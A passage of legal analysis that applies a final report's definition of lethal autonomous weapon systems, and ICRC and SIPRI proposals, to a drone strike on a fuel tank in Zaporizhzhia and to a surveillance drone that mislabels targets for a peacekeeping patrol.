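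Sari's analysis *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes the final report's full definition, which covers weapons and other technology "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target with deadly results, even if no human operator steps in. A drone aimed at a fuel tank can therefore qualify, because the explosion may kill people.

There is an exclusion for targets that people have already determined, which should cover terminal guidance towards a chosen truck. It also covers a "specific group of targets". Before adoption, the chair explained that this means a group the attackers have themselves identified, such as a particular formation. The exclusion does not apply if they name only a class of targets and the software selects targets from it.

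In Zaporizhzhia, people apparently chose the petrol station and the software then picked a propane tank. That looks like choosing within a class, so the definition covers the drone. Russia could argue that the tanks at one named station are a specific group. The chair's explanation doesn't rule this out, and an army could use the same argument for every vehicle in a named village. The definition also depends on what a weapon can do, whereas the exclusion depends on what people decided before a particular attack, so the same drone might be covered on one flight and not on the next.

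Being covered changes little, because the final report requires users to obey IHL, which already prohibited the attack if the station served only civilians. The December text would have gone further by banning weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit. That ban would arguably apply to an experimental drone that nobody could recall and that failed to avoid a wall in a city. Russia could reply that artillery shells also fall short and that the size of the explosion was predictable. The ICRC's restriction of targets to military objectives by nature is harder to evade, because a petrol station's fuel tank is not such an objective, whatever the planners believed about the station's customers.

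The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people would not have covered this strike, since nothing suggests that the software was set to target people. It would have covered the reported test near Bakhmut, in which the drones treated anyone in the area as a target.

### A surveillance drone that only nominates targets

The definition doesn't cover the peacekeeping patrol's drone, because the drone is unarmed and a soldier decides whether to fire. The elements on autonomous weapons therefore place no requirements on the tablet that labels a shovel as a rifle. The December text called for understandable displays, realistic tests and measures against automation bias only for lethal autonomous weapon systems, though the patrol could use them too.

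The answer changes if the drone sends data to a gun that fires by itself. Sari argues that the final wording may cover more than its drafters intended. Earlier drafts spoke of "functionally integrated" components, which implied that a sensor counted only if the weapon needed it. The final wording covers components that operate together, which could include any sensor in a network that might pass a target to an autonomous weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, from which the campaign group takes its name, requires states that have joined the protocol to review new weapons for legality. Under the broader wording, they might have to review surveillance drones as well. Sari doubts the chair's statement that the new phrase meant the same as the old one.

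The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) recommends that governments consider a separate process for decision support systems. This process could require armies to test how often soldiers notice a wrong label, and to tell patrols the results. For now, the farmer depends mainly on rules written for soldiers with binoculars, above all the duty to do everything feasible to check that a target is lawful.
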